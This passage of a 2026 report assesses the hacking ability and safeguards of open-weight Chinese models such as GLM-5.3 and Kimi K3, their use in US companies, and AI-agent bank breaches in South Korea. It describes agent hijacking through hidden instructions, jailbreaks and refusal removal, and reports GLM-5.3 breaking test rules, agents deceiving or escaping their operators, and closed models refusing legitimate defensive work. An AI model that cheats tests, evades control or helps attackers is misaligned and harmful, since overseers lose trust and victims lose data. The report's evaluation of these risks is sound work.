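| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025: school mathematics contests | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

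GLM-5.2 trails the frontier most on long practical work. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scores close to frontier models on science and mathematics tests, but those tests have become too easy to separate good models.

Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote. The answers to a private test are much less likely than those to a public one to have appeared in a model's training data.

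Other testers disagreed about GLM-5.2 partly because they measured different skills. Axios reported that the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep found it as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security research firm Irregular tested it on long attacks with several stages. The model often managed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but never finished a scenario. In June, then, GLM-5.2 could have helped a skilled attacker with parts of an attack, but it could not reliably carry out a whole attack alone.

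GLM-5.2 resisted agent hijacking well. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in an email or document to get an AI agent that reads it for a user to follow them. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks in a simulated office, and none succeeded. An automated system that kept generating new attacks needed more tries to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against the American closed models.

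This protection should survive an open release better than refusals do. A company that runs GLM-5.2 on its own computers has good reason to keep it, because the company doesn't want strangers to take over its agents, while a criminal running the same weights would want to remove the refusals.

### Why two tests of refusals disagreed

CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

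The wording of the requests probably explains most of the conflict. GLM-5.2 also never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating any criminal intent. Its training seems to have made it react more to stated bad intentions than to dangerous work. That stops careless or impulsive users, but serious attackers don't need to state their purpose.

This explanation fits the biology results less well. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American models. SaferAI recorded no refusals on its biology tasks, possibly because its questions looked more like ordinary research. Neither result is reassuring, because anyone can download the model.

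CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so its results apply to the model without any filters Z.ai adds to its own service. CAISI left the model's trained refusals intact. Since users can remove those refusals, CAISI treats its findings as a lower limit on how easy the model is to misuse.

More refusals would also have drawbacks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test, The Next Web reported. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI models because the safeguards on American models blocked its requests. Requests from defenders and attackers often look identical, so a frontier company that wants to serve defenders has to check who its users are. An open-weight developer can no longer do this once it publishes the weights.

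### Kimi K3 completes the network once

A second Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and said it would release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested the model together and found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the newest American models (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026).

Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It did not reach the top milestone, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 flaws, while the American models reached it on about 20. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the American models.

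But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. By then, the best American models succeeded six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3 was therefore about three months behind for an attacker who needs only one success, but much further behind for one who needs a reliable tool.

An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. If every run has an independent 10% chance of success, twelve runs give a 72% chance that at least one works, about the same as one run by the best American model. The 10% is very uncertain, because one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to over 40%. Repeated failures would also alert real defenders, whereas the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems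 once someone had given it a way in.

The Decoder offers a possible reason why Kimi K3 did so much better on general tests than on exploits. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training a model on Fable's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned from Fable's public answers would have seen few good examples of hacking. If that is right, a frontier company's safeguards not only restrict its own users but also slow down the companies copying it.

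### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after GLM-5.2. The company had let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, and says the model's new hacking skills did not rely on anyone else's answers. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that GLM-5.3 used the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the gains came from this kind of training after pretraining. Z.ai thus made a much more dangerous model without repeating the large pretraining run, which is the part of training that regulators can most easily estimate from outside.

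Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Selected security partners could use it in the meantime. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

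Of these protections, only the trained refusals come with the weights, and they were weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

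The delay could still have helped defenders. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, and it offered to scan open-source projects for more. Two weeks is enough time to fix some flaws and warn people about others, but very little time for thousands of organisations to install the fixes.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models best at exploiting flaws. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

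### How close GLM-5.3 came

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compare GLM-5.3 with the company's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April but released only to trusted defenders. AsiaOne reported that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. On this measure, it took under five months for an openly published model to almost match one that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

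Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think open Chinese models are unsafe, but testers without that interest also found that GLM-5.3 is better at hacking than its predecessor. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. In Irregular's tests, it completed 3 of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, while GLM-5.2 had completed none of the long scenarios in an earlier assessment.

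Estimates of the remaining lag differ. The US government estimated about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models, using an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from several tests.

Both figures could be reasonable. GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos at turning a flaw into an attack, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten long scenarios in a similar but not identical test by Irregular. An index that gave more weight to long attacks would show a longer lag. The shorter figure is probably better for planning a defence, because an attacker will pick whichever open model is best at the task.

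Irregular also noticed that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers had explicitly told it not to, reaching the right answer by breaking the test's rules. AsiaOne noted that Reuters had by then counted at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. None of these agents was known to have escaped its operators' control, as the American companies' agents had.

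The next Chinese models may take longer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reported in late November that American restrictions now covered some advanced computers outside China. It said GLM-5.5, expected in November, might slip to 2027, and Moonshot might take a year or more between major models instead of six months. EconoTimes names no source for these dates, so they may be unreliable. If they are right, Chinese developers will fall further behind, particularly since GPT-6 Astra has advanced the frontier again. Even so, GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can gain from further training without a new base model.

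### What the months are worth

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic used the months after April this way, and Fasano and colleagues say its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

A four-month warning helps only those who act on it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out in The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, is more optimistic, arguing that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. He is right that fixes spread too, but a small clinic with no security staff that never hears the warning will still be running the old software when the open model arrives.

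A model's lag behind the frontier also doesn't show whether it is dangerous. If a model is skilled enough to help an amateur break into a poorly defended company, it is as useful to the amateur in August as it would have been in April, even if better models have appeared since. The delay reduces the risk only if defenders have used the time to improve their security.

GLM-5.3, which is on Hugging Face, may be the best hacking model available to attackers who can't get into Anthropic's or OpenAI's restricted programmes. Papadatos makes the broader point that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk. The American models that beat GLM-5.3 in the comparisons above had their external filters switched off by the testers, and criminals can't easily get those versions. The research group Far.ai did find hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok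 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a company can patch such weaknesses once it learns of them.

The release of GLM-5.3 weakens a common defence of open releases, which is that a model adds little risk if people can already get the same abilities elsewhere. The reasoning is sound, but when Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the nearest equivalents were behind registration and filters, so the release added much more risk than the model's rank would suggest. The next open model of similar strength will add less. Even so, a series of developers could each make this argument honestly while the total risk kept rising.

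### Who can still act after release

In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It proposes that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. It also proposes that developers test what a capable attacker could get a model to do after modifying its weights, as well as testing the model as published. This is a considerable change for Z.ai, which published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 in June, but the document does not bind the company.

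The framework sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can release the model openly. In the yellow zone, it should restrict or stage the release, for instance by giving vetted researchers access first. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. The weights became available to everyone after two weeks, so most of the value of staging had to come from what Z.ai and its partners did in that time.

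The developer has the most power before training begins. Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to be one of the most durable protections, since a later user can't reactivate knowledge the model never acquired. It works less well if someone can supply the missing information in a prompt or let the model look it up. It also seems better suited to biology, where the dangerous knowledge is fairly specific, than to hacking, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming.

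After releasing a model, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it. Tse and colleagues suggest relying instead on the sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and China's ModelScope, and on the companies that host them. A distribution site can check who is downloading a model and watch for altered copies. Watching for copies matters because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and republish the model for people who couldn't remove them themselves. Sites can't do this perfectly, because limits on use often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

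Hosting companies may have more influence over how people use GLM-5.2 than its availability for download suggests. The model has about 700 billion parameters. In the compressed form that CAISI ran, each parameter takes one byte, so the weights alone need about 700 gigabytes of memory, more than twenty high-end gaming graphics cards provide. Most people will therefore use the model through a company that runs it for them and can put the filters back. A well-funded criminal group can still buy or rent the hardware, but amateurs would find that harder, so the hosts' filters are still worth having.

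Tse and colleagues leave open who should answer for the harm when someone modifies an open model and uses it in a crime. One sensible approach would be to divide responsibility according to what each party controlled. The person who removed the safeguards would answer for doing so, and a host for running the model without filters. The developer would answer for publishing the model, judged by what it could have learned beforehand about how the model behaves without safeguards. Z.ai could not have prevented every misuse of GLM-5.3, but it knew how well the model could hack and that people would remove its refusals.

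## Chinese open-weight models inside American companies

From April to November 2026, two US House committees investigated American companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models. Republican John Moolenaar chairs one, the Select Committee on China, and Republican Andrew Garbarino chairs the other, the Committee on Homeland Security. Their investigation produced some of the best public evidence on how ordinary businesses use these models and why nobody can measure that use accurately.

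### What the committees asked and found

The chairmen first wrote to Airbnb, the home-rental company, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, on 29 April. They asked which Chinese models the companies used, how they had checked the weights for security problems, and how much customer data the models processed, according to Particle News' *House Republicans Probe Airbnb and Anysphere Over Use of China-Built AI Models*. In late July they sent a similar request to the food-delivery company DoorDash. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff.

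The committees published their report on 20 November, calling the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which covers roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, found no allegation in those pages that any of the companies had broken the law.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had 25 Chinese model families in "non-trivial" use, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one embedded in a larger system might take six months.

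The committees found that American companies use these models widely but that much of the use is hard to track, mainly because companies can use them without paying the developer or signing a contract. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had done either with a Chinese developer. Even a company's own spending records can miss heavy use. Running a model about as good as GPT-4 costs roughly $0.40 per million tokens, according to Mozilla figures reported by Business Standard (2026). At 1,000 tokens per conversation, a model could handle 12 million conversations for about $4,800, which is below the $5,000 cutoff for DoorDash's list.

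The missing contracts also matter for safety, because Alibaba has no list of the companies that run Qwen. If it discovers a flaw in the model, it can't write to all of them the way a carmaker can write to owners about a faulty brake.

### How a Kimi model became Composer 2

To build a product on an open-weight model, a company downloads the weights, usually from Hugging Face, and copies them to servers that it owns or rents. It then trains the model further on its own examples, such as old support conversations or programming tasks. The company can rename the resulting model, add its own instructions and tools, and sell access through an app, which is all that customers see. If a customer builds the app into another product, the people who use that product are one step further from the original developer.

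Anysphere released Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, in March 2026. According to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, Anysphere built it from one of Moonshot AI's Kimi models and said it performed comparably to top OpenAI and Anthropic models at a fraction of the cost. The public learned that Composer 2 was based on a Kimi model only after an independent developer identified it.

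A software firm whose programmers use Cursor may therefore be shipping code written by a model derived from Kimi. The firm might still honestly report in a survey that it doesn't use Chinese AI.

### State influence and safety quality

The chairmen treat this mainly as a threat to national security. *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) quotes their April letter to Airbnb, in which they wrote that firms adopting Chinese models "are importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". They compare the models to Huawei and ZTE equipment, which spread through small American phone networks because it was cheap and worked, until Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. They now want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work.

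DoorDash's answers only partly support the comparison with Huawei. Six months is a long time to replace one model, but a phone company could never have replaced most of its radio equipment almost immediately.

Many of the committees' claims are about the Chinese government and Chinese companies, not the safety of the models. The committees argue that Chinese models censor political topics, that their developers copied American models through fraudulent accounts, and that Beijing supports cheap models to make other countries dependent on them. All of this could be true of a model that refused every dangerous request. Another common worry is that customers' data will end up in China, but the committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces that risk, so it applies much less to Airbnb.

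Weak safeguards are a separate problem, and American open-weight models can have them too. According to the committees, testers cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. The same approach would probably work on an American open-weight model. Replacing Qwen with an American open model would address the worry about Beijing's influence, but not the risk that users could remove the model's refusals.

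The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This safety defect may have a political cause, and it would matter a great deal in a coding tool. But Anysphere trained Composer 2 well beyond its Kimi base, so only a test of Composer 2 itself could show whether it has the defect.

### Why companies choose open weights

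The chairmen accept that companies have good practical reasons to use Chinese open-weight models. In their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they mention competitive performance, lower cost, easier customisation and less reliance on a few closed providers.

Price is probably the most important reason American companies use Chinese open-weight models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), by a policy analyst at a US government commission on China, compares two models that scored the same on a general index of ability in January 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81.

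Model costs can decide whether a start-up survives. The gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, fell from about 50% to minus 50% by June because of what it paid for models, which meant it was spending $1.50 for each dollar of revenue (Constantin, 2026, *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*). Its margin turned positive after it built a model on Kimi K3. In July, nearly 200 American start-ups warned that a ban on Chinese open models would put hundreds of companies out of business (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). The start-ups had an interest in saying so, but Harvey's margins make the warning fairly believable.

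The low prices may not last. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The increase affects customers who rent the model from DeepSeek. A company that has downloaded the weights pays only for its own computers, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the company's copy.

That control is also valuable because a bank or hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending records to an outside AI company. The phone company AT&T now does about 25% of its AI work with open models, some of them Chinese, and expects the share to reach 80%, according to the American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*. AT&T cites lower costs, more control over its data and a wider choice of suppliers.

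Researchers, including safety researchers such as those at CAISI, also benefit because they can examine and retrain open-weight models in ways they can't with closed ones.

None of these benefits depends on the model being Chinese. American companies choose Chinese models largely because the American alternatives are weaker. In the ranking the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

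### What the adoption figures count

| Measure | Recent figure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Chinese models have 17%, 41% or 56%, depending on the method | Requests for a model's files | How much anyone uses the model afterwards |
| Derivative models | More than 113,000 from Qwen | Modified copies that people upload | Private derivatives such as Composer 2 |
| Tokens through routing services | Open models had about a third on one service in late 2025, and 62% on another in August 2026 | Text processed for customers who choose among many models | Direct use of ChatGPT and similar products, and models that companies run themselves |
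| Surveys | 79% of developers use open models and 71% use closed ones | People who use a model at all | How much they use it |
| Users of consumer apps | 700 million a week for ChatGPT in mid-2025 | People | How much they use the app, and often whose model it runs on |

Three counts of model downloads all put China ahead of the United States, but China's share ranges from 17.1% to 56%. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the 56% figure. It tracks about 1,500 major language models and finds that by March 2026 people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. The committees use 41%, which *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙) traces to Hugging Face's spring report. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) gives China 17.1% and the United States 15.8%, but it covers an earlier period and puts 23.8% of downloads in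 a separate category for international and online groups. Some groups repackage other people's models, so a compressed copy of Qwen may not count as Chinese.

A download can represent almost any amount of use. An automatic test that fetches a small model adds a download every time it runs, while Airbnb could handle 80,000 exchanges a day from a single copy. Lambert and Brand also found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads. Qwen's lead comes mostly from small models like these, which are much less useful to a hacker than GLM-5.3.

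Counts of derivatives have similar problems. The American Action Forum reports 113,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, more than for Meta's and Google's models combined. Luong notes that such counts can include compressed copies and blends of existing models, which may involve little new work. Lambert and Brand exclude repackaged copies and anything with five or fewer downloads, and find that 70% of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Chinese models. Counts of public uploads also leave out Composer 2 and Airbnb's versions of Qwen.

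Routing services come closer to measuring use. One, OpenRouter, gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account and records which they choose. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. Open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens by late 2025. Chinese open models averaged 13% of tokens over the year, rising from 1.2% in their weakest week to nearly 30% in their strongest.

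In April the chairmen told Anysphere that Chinese models had grown from 1% to 30% of "global AI workloads". They appear to have taken this from the OpenRouter study. If so, 30% was Chinese models' share on one platform in their best weeks.

Use of open models has grown quickly on these services since then. Mozilla found that eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models in August 2026, by tokens, had open weights, and seven of the eight were Chinese. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that the open-weight share on a similar service from the software company Vercel rose from 28.4% on 24 June to 62% on 22 August, but warns against reading this as a market share. A share can double in two months only if customers can switch very easily, and such customers are likely to be unusually sensitive to price.

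The routing services are also small compared with Google. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) reported about 43 trillion tokens for Chinese and American models on OpenRouter in the first full week of August, a rate of under 200 trillion a month. Google said in October 2025 that its products were already processing 1,300 trillion a month.

In a survey, a developer who tried Qwen once counts as much as one who runs a business on it. Half the developers in Mozilla's survey used both open and closed models. Open models were also 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach finished products.

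### Where the 80% figure came from

In August 2025 Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that a start-up pitching to the firm had an 80% chance of using a Chinese open-source model. Many articles and official papers repeat the figure as the share of American start-ups that use Chinese models, but it was his impression of the companies pitching to his firm and was not based on a survey.

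Sources that repeat the 80% figure disagree about what it covers. Luong calls it a rough estimate and applies it to US start-ups in general. The American Action Forum applies it only to developers who already build with open-source tools. On this narrower reading, if a quarter of start-ups built on open models and 80% of those chose a Chinese one, only a fifth of all start-ups would be using Chinese models.

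### The share of all AI use below the frontier

Nobody has measured how much of the world's AI use runs on models from below-frontier developers, but figures for consumer apps in mid-2025 allow a rough comparison. OpenAI said that about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week, and Google said that more than 450 million used its Gemini app each month. China's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI. Almost all of them were probably using Chinese models, because OpenAI and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. Adding Character.AI's 45 million users gives below-frontier developers about 560 million of the combined 1.7 billion, or about a third.

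This total counts some people twice and mixes weekly users with monthly and occasional ones. It also leaves out Meta, which said in 2025 that a billion people a month used the assistant in its apps. Counting Meta as a below-frontier developer would raise that group's share to 58%, though many of Meta's users may have used the assistant only incidentally.

Revenue figures suggest that open models have a lower share of use. Mozilla estimates that they handle roughly a third of use but earn only 4% of the revenue, which would require closed models to cost about twelve times as much per unit of use. The American Action Forum cites a study that found closed models cost six times as much. At that ratio, 4% of revenue corresponds to 20% of use. This is a weak check because the revenue and price figures may rely partly on data from routing services.

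A reasonable range for the tail's share of worldwide use is 20% to 50%, with a third as the best single guess. The share is probably lower in the United States, perhaps 10% to 30%, because the frontier companies' own apps dominate consumer use there. These ranges are judgements, and they classify use by the underlying model, so an app that a small below-frontier developer builds on Claude counts as frontier use.

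Mozilla found that developers' use of open models was highest in China and East Asia, at 89%, while closed models were ahead in Western Europe and South America. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that use of open-weight models on OpenRouter is skewed towards programming and roleplay. OpenRouter's roleplay category includes adult conversation, which many frontier companies restrict.

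With a third of all use, the tail causes more than half the harm if its average use is more than twice as harmful as the frontier's. With 20% of use, its average use would have to be more than four times as harmful. That average covers very different uses. Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries add a lot to the tail's use but very little to its danger. A criminal running an open model against a bank's network could do enormous damage while adding almost nothing to total use.

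## The South Korean bank breaches of 2026

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker using AI agents stole personal data from several South Korean financial firms. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, calls it the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. The main AI model came from a below-frontier developer, but the attacker also used products from American frontier companies. Many Korean financial firms had also neglected basic security.

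### What the attacker took

The first incidents became known on 30 September. The next day Shinhan Bank reported that the attacker had obtained the names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers. KB Kookmin Bank, Hana Bank and BNK Busan Bank reported breaches on 2 October. By 6 October, seven institutions and at least 68,000 people were known to be affected. The other three institutions were Yegaram Savings Bank, Welcome Savings Bank and the lender Hyundai Capital, according to 뉴스토마토's *경찰, 금융기관 해킹 정식 수사 전환…4개팀 28명 투입* (2026).

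Yegaram and Shinhan accounted for about 96% of those people. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) gives a figure of 40,000 for Yegaram, and Shinhan's was 25,000. KB Kookmin at first reported 119 affected customers, and Hana 89.

On 14 October the Financial Services Commission (FSC), a national regulator, said that 16 firms had reported breaches exposing about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). By then the list included online lenders and cryptocurrency businesses. The October totals may well be too low, because KB Kookmin's own figure had grown from 119 to 2,210 by November (Lee, 2026, *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree*).

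Some of the records contained resident registration numbers, which Koreans use to prove their identity. By mid-October, the FSC had found no evidence that the attacker took account or card numbers. The main danger to customers is therefore fraud, because a caller who knows someone's income and loan limit can pose convincingly as a loan adviser. Hana's chief executive promised full compensation for any losses but said on 19 October that the bank had not confirmed any (Lee, 2026, *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks*).

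These breaches were small by Korean standards. Incidents at the streaming service Tving in June 2026 and the retailer Coupang in 2025 affected nearly 40 million and 33 million users, respectively.

Customers may nonetheless have reacted strongly. Demand deposits, which people can withdraw at any time, fell by about 3% at the five largest banks, from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October, according to *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026). The drop was about $15 billion. Fixed-term deposits fell by about 0.3% after five months of growth.

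It is hard to know how much of this the breaches caused. Demand deposits also rise and fall with paydays, tax dates and the stock market, and the total includes Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank, which reported no leaks. The $15 billion also does not measure the damage, because customers who move their money to another bank have not lost it.

### Who made each tool

Most public information about the AI tools comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, which published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) on 7 October. CrowdStrike's researchers found servers where the attacker had left configuration files and records of AI sessions publicly accessible.

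| Tool | Maker | Use in the campaign, according to CrowdStrike | What the maker could have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | A Chinese security engineer | Main attack tool | Probably nothing after someone downloaded it |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | Main model behind ARTEX | At most, requests from a reseller's account |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Extra sessions in Claude Code | The requests, if the attacker used Z.ai's own service |
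| Grok 4.6 | xAI | Extra sessions in Claude Code | The requests, though possibly under a reseller's name |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | The program in which those sessions ran | Probably little when another company's model did the work |

ARTEX is an open-source agent for penetration testing, or attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. It connects to a separate AI model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. 정 (2026) notes in *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* that users can change both the model and the steps ARTEX follows. In September, ARTEX had won a Chinese competition for AI agents that attack and defend systems.

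Claude Code is Anthropic's program for letting an AI model write and run code on a user's computer. Anthropic built it for its own Claude models, but users can connect it to others, as this attacker did, so Anthropic's part in the case is unclear. *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the attacker asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data and had it draft a security researcher's résumé. But CrowdStrike found that at least some of the Claude Code sessions used GLM-5.3 or Grok 4.6, and according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), the published accounts don't identify the model used in the others. Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

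Many headlines about the breaches mentioned Claude, but few mentioned DeepSeek. Someone compiling incident counts from headlines could easily record the case as a frontier company's failure, even though a Chinese model probably did most of the work in the breaches.

### What officials have confirmed

Korean officials and CrowdStrike have made different claims, and press reports often run them together.

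Officials have said that AI agents were probably involved and that they believe the attacker used ARTEX. On 6 October, President Lee Jae Myung spoke of "signs" of AI agents in at least some of the attacks. Police have not publicly named a suspect. According to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026), they were still considering both an individual and an organised group on 8 October, and most of the 28 internet addresses they had linked to the attacks served only to hide the attacker's location. In mid-October the FSC was still investigating whether one group had breached all 16 firms.

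CrowdStrike provided the list of models and described the attacker as a Chinese speaker who wanted money. It holds that view of the attacker with "moderate confidence", based on the Chinese origin of ARTEX and on prompts written in Chinese. It also thinks that personal details in the résumé request, including an age of 26 and a location in Guangdong province, probably belong to the attacker. These details are weak evidence because the user first entered a birth date that would make the person 19, and because people invent details for résumés, especially if they are planning a crime.

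Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, warned against blaming China just because the tool was Chinese, since anyone in the world can download one. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case. The motive is uncertain too. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by the news site BleepingComputer, the attacker had no specific plan to make money. That doesn't fit well with the questions about selling data.

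CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks like these and benefits when they alarm people, so its language warrants some caution. There is much less reason to doubt its list of tools, which is based on the attacker's own files.

### What each developer could have stopped

ARTEX automates break-ins, which makes it useful to both a bank's security team and a thief. Its developer had the most influence over how it would be used before publishing it, and could have offered it only to organisations that proved their identity. Instead, the project's page told users not to test real online systems, an instruction a criminal could ignore.

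On 8 October ARTEX's developer, who goes by Autumn-27, stopped public releases and denied responsibility for illegal use, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). This came too late to do much good, because existing copies still work. South Korea's Financial News reported that day that observers had seen hundreds of servers around the world running ARTEX. Three weeks later, CrowdStrike described a separate espionage campaign in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). The group behind it had also combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another company's model.

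DeepSeek could in principle have screened the requests, but CrowdStrike thinks the attacker reached its model through a reseller, a company that buys access to many models and sells it on. If the reseller passed the requests to DeepSeek, DeepSeek would have seen them mixed in with requests from the reseller's other customers. If the reseller ran its own copy, DeepSeek would not have received them. The reseller was probably best placed to notice one customer working through a list of Korean banks. Resellers get little attention in AI safety law, although they can see who is paying.

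Z.ai could have monitored the GLM-5.3 sessions only if they ran on its own service, and the published accounts don't establish whether they did, whereas xAI does not publish Grok 4.6's weights, so it could have screened the requests wherever they came from. Anthropic could also have screened the question about selling stolen data if a Claude model handled it, and that question was much more obviously criminal than a request to test a server.

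The technical requests alone would have revealed little about the user's intent, since banks also use AI to attack their own systems. Woori Bank, for example, does this with a tool from the Korean firm Theori. The best clue would have been the pattern of targets, because a real tester rarely has permission from a dozen competing banks in the same week. The attacker split the work among at least three models, so each developer may have seen only part of that pattern.

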